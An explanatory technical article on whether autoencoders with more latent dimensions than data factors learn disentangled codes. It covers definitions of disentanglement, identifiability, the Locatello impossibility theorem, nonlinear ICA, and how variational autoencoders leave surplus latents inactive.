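# Do models with more latent dimensions than independent factors disentangle without being trained to?

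## What are factors, latent dimensions and disentanglement?

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model describes each item of data, usually an image, by a short list of numbers. Researchers want each number to stand for one property that a person would recognise, such as an object's position or size. With such a description, someone could change an object's size without changing its position, or check which properties a classifier relies on. Most of this work is unsupervised, meaning that the training images have no labels and the model is given neither the properties nor how many there are. Its builder still has to fix the length of the list in advance, and usually makes it longer than should be needed. Whether having spare numbers leads the model to separate the properties, one per number, depends a good deal on how separation is defined.

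*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual assumption that some process first draws values for a handful of factors of variation (factors for short), quantities that can each change on their own, and then turns those values into an observation. The d factors form a vector z, and the observation is x = g(z), where g is a generating process that the model has no direct access to.

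In a set of small pictures of a white square on a black background, only the square's horizontal position p and width s vary. The pictures therefore have d = 2 factors, even though each picture of 64 by 64 pixels contains 4,096 numbers. A neural network called the encoder, f, maps each picture x to a code ẑ = f(x) of m numbers, each of which is called a latent dimension, or latent. If m is larger than d, the m − d left over are spare dimensions.

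Informally, a code is disentangled when a change in one factor changes one latent. Sliding the square sideways, for example, should change only one number in the code. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues described this as the key intuition and added that no formal definition was generally accepted. Several definitions are still in use, and they differ most when a model has more latents than factors.

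### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, split the intuition into three properties:

- **Modularity:** each latent carries information about at most one factor.
- **Compactness:** only one latent carries each factor. (Ridgeway and Mozer allow "one or a few"; the strict version is one.)
- **Explicitness:** a simple rule, typically a linear one, turns the code back into the value of each factor.

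The names vary between papers. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) uses "disentanglement" for modularity alone and "completeness" for compactness.

The square example is enough to distinguish the properties. In the table, i is the index of the square's position, from 0 to 31, and j is the index of its width, from 0 to 5.

| Code | What the latents hold | Modular | Compact | Explicit |
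|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p, s) | position; width | yes | yes | yes |
| (p, p, s) | position twice; width | yes | no | yes |
| (p − s/2, p + s/2) | left edge; right edge | no | no | yes |
| (6i + j, 0) | both factors packed into one number; nothing | no | yes | no |
| (i in shuffled order, s) | position under an arbitrary renumbering; width | yes | yes | no |

The code made of the two edges loses no information about the square, because position is the average of the two edges and width is their difference. Yet moving the square changes both latents, and so does widening it. A code like this, in which single latents mix several factors, is entangled. Eastwood and colleagues give a similar example, a linear mix in which every latent is equally informative about every factor. A linear readout recovers all the factors perfectly, but the code still gets the worst possible score for modularity.

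The packed code fails in the opposite way. It stores each factor in only one latent, but uses the same latent for every factor. Recovering the width requires taking the remainder after dividing that latent's value by six, which no linear rule can do.

A modular code can also lose information. For example, the code (p, p) is perfectly modular but doesn't encode the width. Ridgeway and Mozer therefore use the explicitness score to check that the code covers every factor. A code is fully disentangled when it is modular, compact, and covers every factor.

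### Three readings of "disentangled" when latents outnumber factors

When there are as many latents as factors (m = d), modularity and compactness are hard to separate, because a modular code has only enough latents to give each factor one. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Measuring Disentanglement* that perfect modularity then implies perfect compactness, provided the code represents every factor.

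That link no longer holds when a model has spare dimensions. If all m latents carry information, each about just one factor, and m is larger than d, then at least two latents must share a factor and the code is not compact. Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* that a model cannot be both perfectly modular and perfectly compact once it uses more latents than there are factors. Saying that a model with spare dimensions has disentangled its data could therefore mean three different things.

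**Every latent is clean.** This is modularity with the added requirement that no factor is lost. Several latents may copy the same factor or split it, with each holding part of it.

**Every factor has exactly one latent.** This is full disentanglement, and by the counting argument it requires m − d latents to carry no information. Eastwood and colleagues describe the ideal as a one-to-one match between latents and factors, with "dead" units for the surplus. A model that meets this standard has separated the factors and left exactly the right number of latents unused, without being given that number.

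**Some subset of the latents recovers the factors.** *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about testing disentanglement scores, defines recovery this way for codes whose length differs from the number of factors. A code of m latents recovers d factors if some d of those latents together recover them, no matter how entangled the rest are.

Codes with three latents for the square show where the readings part company.

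| Code | Every latent clean | One latent per factor | A subset recovers the factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p, s, 0) | yes | yes | yes |
| (p, p, s) | yes | no | yes |
| (p, s, p + s/2) | no | no | yes |
| (coarse position, fine position, s) | yes | no | no |
| (p + s, p − s, 2p + s) | no | no | no |

The code with coarse and fine position splits position across two latents, like the tens and units digits of a number. Each latent depends only on position, but neither is enough to determine it, so no choice of two latents recovers both factors. Hsu and colleagues saw this kind of split in real models, which used several latents for one factor because each latent could take only ten values and some factors took as many as 40.

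The right reading depends partly on the purpose. Ridgeway and Mozer leave compactness out of their definition, partly because requiring the smallest possible code leaves few acceptable solutions and can trap the optimiser in a poor one, while allowing redundancy leaves many equivalent solutions. Carbonneau and colleagues and Hsu and colleagues also put modularity first. The subset reading is lenient, but it is hard to apply in practice because someone has to find the subset, and with unlabelled data there is nothing to distinguish the good latents from the tangled ones.

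### Factors that go round in a circle

Ridgeway and Mozer's other reason for dropping compactness is that some factors do not fit into one latent. If the square can rotate by an angle θ and has a mark on one side, every orientation looks different. An orientation of 359 degrees looks almost the same as one of 1 degree, but the numbers are far apart. The pair (sin θ, cos θ) avoids this jump by using two latents that both encode only θ, so it is modular but not compact.

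The obstacle is topological, so a better network does not remove it. Suppose a continuous function h gives each orientation θ a single number. The difference h(θ) − h(θ + 180°) reverses sign when θ turns through half a circle, so somewhere along the way it must be zero, and there two opposite orientations share a number. Only a function with a jump can give every orientation its own number. *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* (Batson, Haaf and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in autoencoders for particle physics. Autoencoders are networks that compress data into latents and then rebuild it. Standard networks compute continuous functions, so one that squeezes a circle into a single latent has to pull neighbouring points apart somewhere, and it rebuilds the data badly near that point.

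"One latent per factor" can therefore be an impossible standard for a periodic factor, and using two latents for rotation is arguably not a mistake. A model can also need more than d latents, so some dimensions that look spare are actually needed.

### What "independent" means

The number d is supposed to count independent factors, and several ideas hide in that word. Joshi and colleagues separate them with an electrical circuit. Current flows through a resistor, and sensors record the result. Four quantities matter: the ambient temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V. An engineer can measure each of the four on its own, but cannot set each on its own, because two physical laws tie them together:

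R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)) and V = IR

Here R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α describes how strongly the material's resistance changes with temperature. T and I together determine R and V. The four quantities are subject to two constraints, which leaves two degrees of freedom, a number Joshi and colleagues call the effective dimensionality. When we ask whether a model has spare dimensions, d is this effective dimensionality rather than the total number of quantities.

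Suppose a model with m = 4 learns the code (T, R, I, V). If all four quantities count as factors, the code is perfectly disentangled, with one latent for each. If only the two free quantities, T and I, count, the same code has two spare dimensions. R duplicates the information in T, and V mixes T with I, so the latent for V is entangled. Joshi and colleagues regard either level of description as valid, since a network trained without labels is not given Ohm's law, and a latent that tracks voltage is a correct representation of that quantity. Which level is appropriate depends on how the code will be used.

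Statistical independence is a further condition. A thermostat could make T and I rise and fall together without removing either degree of freedom. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of a set of fruit pictures, where type and colour are separate ideas but knowing the type helps a lot in predicting the colour. Factors that share information lower a code's modularity, because a latent that carries one of them also carries some information about the other.

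Knowing that there are two factors also doesn't tell us which two they are. The square's left and right edges describe it as completely as its position and width do. Position and width have the advantage that each can take its full range whatever the value of the other, whereas the left edge can never pass the right.

### Identifiability

Disentanglement is a property of one trained model. A learning problem is identifiable when every model that fits the data equally well recovers the same factors. This distinction matters for claims about how likely disentanglement is. Unless the problem is identifiable, a model can be disentangled through luck or a quirk of training even though other models that fit equally well are entangled.

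The usual definition of "the same factors" allows reordering and rescaling, because nothing in the pictures determines whether width should be the first latent or the second, or whether its unit should be pixels or millimetres. Joshi and colleagues write the condition as f(g(z)) = h(z), where h is a transformation from an allowed set. In the strictest case, h only permutes the factors and multiplies each by a constant. A somewhat wider set lets each factor be transformed by its own invertible function, so a latent may hold p³ instead of p.

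An even looser standard is recovery up to an invertible linear mix, h(z) = Az + b, where A is an invertible matrix and b is a constant shift. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved this form of recovery for a family of discriminative models that includes ordinary classifiers. This guarantee is useful because a linear classifier that works on one model's code has an exact counterpart for the other's. But it allows one network to learn position and width while another learns the two edges. Lachapelle, Rodriguez and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, say that this equivalence is not enough for disentanglement, since the matrix may still mix the factors. They require a one-to-one match between factors and latents.

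All these definitions assume m = d, as does the result Eastwood and colleagues use to connect the two vocabularies. They show that, under a suitable measure of how much each latent matters, perfect modularity, compactness and prediction of the factors together imply recovery up to reordering and individual curves. The definitions need an extension when there are spare dimensions, which is why Joshi and colleagues introduced theirs in terms of subsets.

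### The variational autoencoder and two datasets

Many of the best-known experiments on unsupervised disentanglement use a variational autoencoder, or VAE. Its encoder gives, for every image, a mean and a variance for each latent. The model draws a random value from each of the resulting bell curves, and a second network, the decoder, rebuilds the image from the draws. Researchers then usually take the means as the code. Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, write the quantity that training maximises for each image x in a form equivalent to this:

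L(x) = E[log p(x | ẑ)] − β · KL(q(ẑ | x) ‖ p(ẑ))

The first term, reconstruction, measures how probable the decoder makes the original image, averaged over random draws of the latents. The second, the KL penalty, measures how far the encoder's distribution for this image, q(ẑ | x), is from a fixed prior p(ẑ), usually a standard bell curve for each latent. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. Neither term includes the factors.

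The weight β sets how much the penalty counts relative to reconstruction. At β = 1 the formula is the ordinary VAE. *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) introduced the adjustable weight as a way to get factorised codes from raw images without labels. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) explains the effects of a larger β by splitting the average penalty into the information that the latents carry about the image and the distance between the prior and the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. Penalising the distance more heavily pushes the latents towards independence from one another, but a larger β also penalises the information more heavily, which makes reconstructions worse. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) analyses the same trade-off with rate–distortion theory, which describes how accurately data can be reconstructed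 from a limited amount of information.

Checking whether a code is disentangled requires knowing the true factors, so researchers test on artificial images. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) has 737,280 black-and-white images, each showing one flat shape: a square, an ellipse or a heart, in 6 sizes, 40 orientations round the full circle, and 32 positions along each axis. Colour is nominally a sixth factor, but it is always white, so only five factors vary. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018), known as Shapes3D, has 480,000 colour images of a solid object. Its six factors are the hues of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size, shape and orientation. Orientation runs only from −30 to 30 degrees, so it never wraps round, but hue is periodic because it is a position on the colour wheel.

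Both datasets contain every combination of factor values exactly once, so their factors are statistically independent, unlike those of fruit. Locatello and colleagues gave all their models ten latents, as was standard in earlier work. That leaves five spare dimensions on dSprites and four on Shapes3D, or fewer if a periodic factor takes up two.

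## Why would spare dimensions make disentanglement unlikely?

Training rewards an autoencoder for reconstructing images, and a code that mixes the factors can do this as well as one that separates them. Spare dimensions add more ways to mix the factors. By this argument, a trained model will almost certainly end up with a mixed code.

The claim about rebuilding pictures holds with or without spare dimensions. Whether spare dimensions make disentanglement less likely depends on what "disentangled" means, and under one definition they help. The conclusion about trained models also assumes that training does not favor some codes over others that work equally well, which is often false.

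### Mixing the code costs nothing

Take the white square again, and a model with exactly two latents. Suppose the encoder f outputs position and width, and the decoder r rebuilds every picture perfectly, so that r(f(x)) = x. Now choose any invertible function h that turns one code into another. Build a new encoder that applies h after f, and a new decoder that undoes h before doing anything else:

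r(h⁻¹(h(f(x)))) = r(f(x)) = x

Every reconstruction stays exactly the same. If h turns (p, s) into the left and right edges, the new model is entangled, but any loss that only compares pictures with their reconstructions has the same value for the old and new models.

The clearest case is the linear autoencoder, where the data determine the subspace that the latents span but not the axes within it. If a matrix B encodes and a matrix A decodes, *Complex-Valued Autoencoders* (2011) writes this symmetry as E(A, B) = E(AC, C⁻¹B), where E is the reconstruction error and C is any invertible matrix. With ten latents, C has 100 entries, so each solution belongs to a 100-dimensional family of equally good ones. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) finds that these solutions form flat sets rather than isolated low points. The loss has a single minimum when it is treated as a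 function of the subspace alone, ignoring the choice of axes.

Deep networks usually have the same symmetry at the code. The encoder's last layer and the decoder's first layer are typically linear, so their weights can absorb C and C⁻¹ exactly, and the network needs no extra capacity to hold a linearly mixed code. But if the mixing function h is curved, the decoder has to be flexible enough to undo it.

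### The impossibility theorem

The left edge can never pass the right, so the two latents in the edge code are not statistically independent, whereas position and width are. A stricter objective that also required independent latents could therefore rule out the edge code, but that may not be enough for the model to find the factors. Several variants of the VAE add roughly this requirement.

Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that independence is not enough. Their Theorem 1 concerns any d > 1 independent factors whose joint distribution has a density p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d). For any such factors there are infinitely many one-to-one functions φ, from the range of z onto itself, with two properties:

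- φ(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, so its components are also independent.
- ∂φᵢ/∂zⱼ is non-zero almost everywhere for every i and j, so each new component depends on every old factor.

The proof builds φ explicitly, in four moves.

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, uᵢ = P(zᵢ ≤ vᵢ), where vᵢ is the factor's value. The percentiles are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile into the matching value of a standard bell curve. The factors are now d independent standard Gaussians.
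3. Multiply the vector by an orthogonal matrix A (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries. A cloud of independent standard Gaussians is perfectly round, so turning it leaves its distribution unchanged.
4. Undo the second move and then the first, which restores each component's original range and distribution.

Only A mixes the components, because the other steps act on each one separately. The derivative of φᵢ with respect to factor j is therefore Aᵢⱼ times a non-zero quantity. Locatello and colleagues construct infinitely many suitable matrices of the form A = I − 2vvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and v is a unit vector. The first entry of v is √α, where α is between 0 and 0.5, and the other entries are all √((1 − α)/(d − 1)). Each α gives a different A, and none of its entries is zero.

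Some numbers make the construction less abstract. With d = 2 and α = 0.1, the rows of A are (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.6, −0.8). Treat the square's position and width as continuous, and describe each by its percentile:

| Position, width | New latent 1, new latent 2 |
|---|---|
| 50th, 50th | 50th, 50th |
| 90th, 50th | 85th, 22nd |
| 50th, 90th | 22nd, 15th |

Sliding or widening the square changes both new latents. Yet over the whole dataset, the new latents are independent and have the same distributions as position and width.

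Suppose that in one world nature draws z and renders the picture g(z), and in another it draws ẑ = φ(z) directly and renders g(φ⁻¹(ẑ)). Both worlds produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so a method given only the pictures must give the same answer in both. If its code is disentangled with respect to z, it is entangled with respect to ẑ, so the method must be wrong in at least one world. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this result holds even with infinitely many pictures, where a simple supervised method such as nearest-neighbour classification would converge on the right answer.

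The theorem covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also assumes continuous factors, which the standard test datasets do not have, but a similar problem arises with discrete factors. In dSprites, every combination of horizontal position and size is equally common, so any reshuffling of the 192 combinations preserves the distribution. Most reshufflings are very jagged and would be hard for a neural network to learn, but the theorem's φ is smooth whenever the factors' distributions are.

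### The older result from signal separation

The core idea predates 2019. Independent component analysis tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them, such as separate voices from several microphones. In 1952 Georges Darmois published a construction showing that independence alone is not enough to recover the sources when the mixing is nonlinear, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised it in 1999.

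His construction can make the edge code's two latents independent. The first latent is still the left edge, and the second becomes the right edge's percentile among all pictures with the same left edge. A value of 0.5, for example, means the median right edge for squares with that left edge. This percentile is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the left edge is, so the two latents are independent, and together they still determine the picture. But both are entangled, since the left edge itself mixes position with width.

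The general recipe, which Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023), in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised Deep Learning*, set out, works through the observed numbers one at a time:

zᵢ = P(Xᵢ ≤ xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The results are always independent and uniform, and the first depends only on the first measurement, x₁. If independence were enough to identify the true sources, whichever measurement came first would have to be one of them, which Hyvärinen and colleagues call absurd. Theorem 1 goes further than the older work by constructing codes in which every latent depends on every factor.

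This problem depends on the mixing being nonlinear. If the observations are an invertible linear mix of independent factors, and at most one factor is Gaussian, linear ICA recovers the factors up to order and scale, because no other linear mixtures of them are independent. Linear ICA fails when two or more factors are Gaussian, because rotating Gaussian factors scaled to equal variance doesn't change the distribution of the data. Statisticians have long known this problem in factor analysis as the rotation of the factors.

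A standard VAE has both problems, because its decoder is nonlinear and its prior is a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction. Hyvärinen and colleagues therefore suggest treating it as a nonlinear relative of principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. On that view, the low-dimensional surface a VAE finds is meaningful, but its individual coordinates aren't guaranteed to be. Later theorems show that the factors can be recovered if we assume more than independence. For example, *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) assumes a condition called functional orthogonality.

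Even a model with exactly as many latents as factors, and so no spare dimensions, has infinitely many entangled codes that fit the data as well as the disentangled one.

### What spare dimensions add

Identifiability theory typically assumes that the number of latent dimensions, m, equals the number of independent factors, d, but Joshi and colleagues observe that in practice m is usually larger, often by a wide margin.

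With spare dimensions, the codes occupy a d-dimensional surface inside a larger space. The decoder only has to work on that surface, which makes several new kinds of code possible.

- **Duplicates.** The code (p, p, s) is one example.
- **Splitting.** Coarse and fine position are one case. Joshi and colleagues give another from their electrical circuit, in which latents a₁ and a₂ determine the voltage through V = √(a₁² + a₂²), although neither one predicts it.
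- **Curved embeddings.** The code can trace a bent path through the extra dimensions. In (p, p², s) the position runs along a parabola, and a spiral would do as well.
- **Noise.** A latent can carry something that has nothing to do with the factors, such as the grain of a photograph, and the decoder can ignore it.

A model with spare dimensions can still mix the factors in the ordinary way, across more latents. Much of what the spare dimensions newly allow is fairly harmless. A duplicate latent still represents a single factor, and a noisy latent does not corrupt the others. Extra latents that blend the factors, like the third latent in (p, s, p + s/2), do serious damage, but how much depends on whether those latents count when disentanglement is assessed.

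### Counting the clean codes

This rough count is an illustration, not a measurement on trained networks. Suppose a code has m latents, each a weighted sum of d factors, so that m × d weights describe the whole code. For a latent to be clean, all but one of its weights must be zero, which is d − 1 conditions. Making all m latents clean takes m(d − 1) conditions and leaves m weights free. The number of conditions is called the codimension of the set of clean codes.

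The other two readings have their own counts. If each factor must have exactly one latent and the surplus must carry nothing, only d weights can be non-zero, and the codimension is d(m − 1). If it is enough that some d of the latents recover the factors, only those d latents have to be clean, and the codimension is d(d − 1) however many others there are. With five factors the counts are:

| Reading of "disentangled" | Conditions at m = 5 | Conditions at m = 10 |
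|---|---|---|
| Every latent clean | 20 | 40 |
| One latent per factor, the rest empty | 20 | 45 |
| Some subset recovers the factors | 20 | 20 |

Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution meet even one such condition with probability zero, so we can't expect exact disentanglement by chance even at m = 5. The number of conditions matters once small errors are acceptable. If an unwanted weight may be up to a tenth of the wanted one, each condition cuts the chance by a factor of very roughly ten, giving something like 1 in 10²⁰ for twenty conditions and 1 in 10⁴⁰ for forty. Latents can be assigned to factors in several ways, which raises both probabilities, but not nearly enough to close the gap between them.

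Spare dimensions improve the odds on the subset reading, because ten latents contain 252 different sets of five and any one of them can satisfy it. This raises the chance about 252-fold, from 1 in 10²⁰ to about 1 in 4 × 10¹⁷, so disentanglement remains extremely unlikely.

### Latents that read random directions

The effect is easier to see with two factors and a looser standard. If position and width are scaled to have equal variance, they can be drawn as the two axes of a plane. Each latent corresponds to one direction in this plane, chosen at random. A latent counts as clean if its direction lies within 10 degrees of an axis.

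A latent that encodes minus the position is as good as one that encodes the position, so distinct directions span 180 degrees. Clean directions take up 20 degrees around each of the two axes. A single latent is clean with probability 40/180, or 22%, and all m latents are clean with probability (2/9)ᵐ.

A given factor has no clean latent with probability (8/9)ᵐ, and both factors lack one with probability (7/9)ᵐ. The chance that at least one factor lacks a clean latent is therefore 2(8/9)ᵐ − (7/9)ᵐ, so the chance that each factor has at least one is 1 − 2(8/9)ᵐ + (7/9)ᵐ.

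| Latents (m) | All latents clean | Each factor has at least one clean latent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 17% |
| 10 | about 3 in 10 million | about 47% |
| 50 | about 2 in 10³³ | over 99% |

(At m = 2 the first figure is the larger because half of those cases have both latents on the same factor, which loses the other.)

Spare dimensions may therefore help by one standard and hurt by another. The fifty random latents almost certainly include a good latent for each factor, but they are still badly entangled as a set. They cannot be fully disentangled because a random direction always carries some information, so the surplus latents are never inactive.

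The encouraging figures in that column depend heavily on there being only two factors. In higher dimensions, random directions almost never land near an axis. A single latent is clean 4.6% of the time with three factors and 0.17% of the time with five. For a 50% chance that every factor has a clean latent, a model needs 11 latents with two factors, about 100 with three and about 5,900 with five. A model of dSprites with ten latents would be very unlikely to disentangle the factors by chance.

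### From "many entangled codes exist" to "training finds one"

The argument so far is about which codes are possible. To conclude that a trained model will probably be entangled, we also have to assume that training picks among equally good codes more or less at random.

A small example shows why that does not follow automatically. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) describes a simulated coin. The computer draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is not negative. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so no number of tosses can identify μ and σ separately. But a fitting program that starts at σ = 1 and adjusts only μ will return σ = 1 every time. Its estimate of σ is therefore predictable even though the model is non-identifiable. If the true σ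 happens to be 1, the estimate will also be correct, but not because of the data.

Locatello and colleagues did not claim otherwise. In 2019 they wrote that the theorem does not make disentanglement impossible in practice, since real data may have structure that a suitable inductive bias can exploit. Their 2020 commentary adds that some models may "naturally converge" to the disentangled solution. The theorem shows that, when this happens, something other than the fit to the data must be responsible. It puts no probability on its happening. (The thousands of models that they trained, whose scores depended heavily on the random seed, are separate evidence.)

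In at least one set-up, however, training does not favour any orientation of the code. The model is an autoencoder with linear layers on both sides of the code. The starting weights of those layers are drawn independently from bell curves centred on zero, and the model is trained by plain gradient descent on reconstruction error. Rotating the code space turns any starting point into another that is equally probable. The loss does not change under rotation, so each training step rotates in the same way, and the finished code is as likely as any rotated version of it. The original argument therefore holds in this case. Only luck could line the axes up with the factors, and the random-direction picture is roughly right.

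Small departures from that set-up break the tie. Adam, a popular optimiser, scales the step for each weight separately, so it does not treat all rotations alike. A VAE's encoder sets the amount of noise added to each latent separately. Nonlinear code units also matter. In *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) note that with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, the exact symmetry shrinks from all invertible mixtures to a separate positive rescaling of each unit.

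Their main result shows that even plain training can favour some solutions over others with the same loss. They study linear autoencoders with fewer latents than input numbers, so perfect reconstruction is impossible. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the quantity Q = WᵀW − UUᵀ, where W is the decoder's weights and U is the encoder's, never changes, so the starting weights determine how the scale divides between encoder and decoder. Practical training takes finite steps on small random batches. Once the model reaches the best solutions, the encoder's gradient is exactly zero on every batch but the decoder's is not, and Q can then only grow. The decoder's weights drift upwards and the encoder's shrink, although the network still computes the same function.

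The drift is slow, taking on the order of B/η² steps, where B is the batch size and η is the step size. For B = 100 and η = 0.01, that is about a million steps. The drift stops when the weights grow so large that training would become unstable, and Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth predict that all the scales end at about the same value.

This preference does not help with disentanglement because it determines the size of the latents but not their rotation, which decides whether they are entangled. The drift also requires reconstruction error. A linear autoencoder with enough latents to reconstruct its data perfectly has no error on any batch, so the gradient is zero and the drift stops.

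Other preferences do fix the axes, and a slight asymmetry in the objective is enough to do so. A penalty on large weights, applied equally to all latents, still allows a continuous family of rotated solutions. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) proves that a penalty with a different strength for each latent removes that freedom, so the latents line up with the principal components.

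But the principal components, the directions in which the pictures vary most, need not be the factors. Each may well combine position with width, so training can reliably select one code that is still entangled. Locatello and colleagues make this point when they ask for inductive biases in both the model and the data. The model must favour particular solutions, and the data must be such that those solutions match the real factors.

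There is also evidence that training does not fill spare dimensions at random. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) retrained autoencoders with twice as many latents as factors and measured how strongly the decoder responded to small changes in the code. The response to the surplus latents was very near zero, so they were easy to identify as inactive. The other responses were similar in size, which the paper attributes to strong weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks the weights. If every latent had read an independent random direction, as in the two-factor example, none would have been inactive. But leaving the surplus unused does not separate the factors within the active latents, and the paper still ran linear ICA on the trained codes to look for better axes.

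## What does a variational autoencoder do with dimensions it does not need?

A variational autoencoder (VAE) mostly stops using dimensions it does not need. The KL term penalizes every latent that carries information, and training switches a latent off when it improves the reconstruction too little to offset the penalty. A VAE can therefore leave surplus latents unused without being given the number of factors.

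For one picture and one latent, suppose that the encoder outputs a mean μ and a noise variance v. Measured against a standard bell curve, the penalty is

KL = ½(μ² + v − log v − 1)

This penalty is zero only when μ = 0 and v = 1. A latent with those values for every picture is pure noise, so the decoder does best to ignore it. For a latent to be useful, its mean has to vary from picture to picture, which raises μ². Its noise also has to shrink so that the decoder can tell the means apart, which raises −log v.

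### The threshold in a linear model

A VAE with a linear encoder and decoder is simple enough to solve exactly. Take one direction in which the data vary, with variance λ, and call a picture's coordinate along it x. The encoder sets μ = ax and adds noise of variance v. The decoder multiplies the result by w, and assumes that real pictures scatter around its output with variance σ². Training then minimises

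(1/2σ²)[(1 − wa)²λ + w²v] + (β/2)[a²λ + v − log v − 1]

The first bracket contains the error from reconstructing x incompletely and the latent noise that passes through the decoder. For any given w, the best encoder has a = w/(w² + βσ²) and v = βσ²/(w² + βσ²). Substituting these values and writing k for w² + βσ² leaves

(β/2)[λ/k + log(k/βσ²)]

This expression falls as k grows towards λ and rises afterwards. But k cannot be smaller than βσ², because w² cannot be negative, so there are two cases:

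- If λ > βσ², the best decoder has w² = λ − βσ² and the latent is active. Its noise variance is βσ²/λ, and its average KL cost is ½ log(λ/βσ²).
- If λ ≤ βσ², the best decoder has w = 0. The latent returns to the prior and costs nothing.

Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, found this threshold for the ordinary VAE by checking when an empty latent is stable. They also noted that changing β has the same effect on training as changing σ², apart from the learning rate. Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, proved the version with β for a wider class of linear models, including ones trained to output something other than their input.

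Now give the model ten latents. The data have two strong directions, with variances 9 and 4, and many weak ones with variance 0.5 each. With σ² = 1, the best values of w² are:

| β | Direction with variance 9 | Direction with variance 4 | Each of eight weak directions | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8.6 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

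Exactly two latents stay active for any β from 0.5 up to just under 4. The range is wide because the data have a large gap in variance between strong and weak directions. If the variances decreased gradually, the number of active latents would change with almost every change in β.

The threshold depends on variance, so the number of latents the model uses reflects the number of high-variance directions in the data, which can differ from the number of factors. The model can fail to encode a factor that changes only a few pixels, yet use a latent for a strong source of noise.

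### Why one direction does not spread over several latents

The threshold alone doesn't quite explain why eight latents end up empty. Two strong directions could also be spread thinly across all ten.

In a standard VAE, splitting a direction between latents increases the loss. Suppose two latents carry the direction with variance 9 equally, each with w = 2, so that the sum of w² is still 8. The loss now penalizes both latents for the information they share. With β = 1, by a formula that Lucas and colleagues derive, the increase is ½ log(25/9), or about 0.51 nats per picture (a nat is about 1.44 bits). This is substantial compared with the 1.10 nats needed when one latent carries the direction alone.

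Unneeded latents end up empty only because the encoder sets a separate noise level for each latent. When Wang and Ziyin fix the same noise level for all latents, rotating the code does not change the objective. The model still drops the weak directions, but the strong ones may spread over all ten latents and leave none empty.

Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023), in *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE*, followed the training process itself in the smallest case with a spare dimension, one factor and two latents. Their data had a signal of strength ρ on top of background noise of strength η, and the decoder's assumed noise variance was 1. Early in training the two latents overlapped, and later the overlap fell to zero. The final state depended on β:

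- Below η, one latent carried the factor and the spare one fitted background noise.
- Between η and ρ + η, one latent carried the factor and the spare one was off.
- Above ρ + η, both were off, however long training lasted.

The model recovered the signal best at β = η, with or without the spare latent, but it converged much more slowly when the spare latent was present. Ichikawa and Hukushima describe the final codes as disentangled because the latents no longer overlap. But there was only one factor, so their result concerns whether a VAE splits one factor across latents, not whether it separates two factors.

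### The polarised regime

Nonlinear VAEs often show a similar division, which Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) named the polarised regime in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*. In their definition, active latents have noise variance far below 1. Passive latents have means close to 0 and noise variance close to 1, and changing them does not affect the decoder's output. On several datasets, they found that VAEs reached this regime very early in training.

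In the linear example at β = 1, the active latents have noise variances of 1/9 and 1/4, well below the inactive latents' noise variance of 1. A direction with variance 1.1 would also pass the threshold, but its latent would have a noise variance of 0.91, so it would not clearly belong to either group. Real data can produce such borderline cases.

Later work by Bonheme and Grześ added a third group, mixed latents, which are active for some pictures and inactive for others. If only some of the white squares had a mark on one side, a latent for full orientation might be active only for those. In *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models*, Clapham, Bonheme and Grześ (2026) used entropy to measure how much each latent's mean varies over a dataset. They trained convolutional models on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of toys (smallNORB) and dSprites.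 After training, a few latents had high entropy and the rest clustered near zero, with a clear gap between the two groups. Some of the inactive latents had gained information during training and then lost it, presumably because other latents had made them redundant.

The inactive latents still held a little information. Clapham and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the latents, adding them in order of entropy. On the raw values, accuracy stopped improving once all the active latents were included. When they rescaled every latent to the same size, adding the inactive ones improved accuracy slightly further. Such a code therefore does not strictly have one latent per factor and nothing in the rest, although the leftover information is so faint that the decoder makes little use of it.

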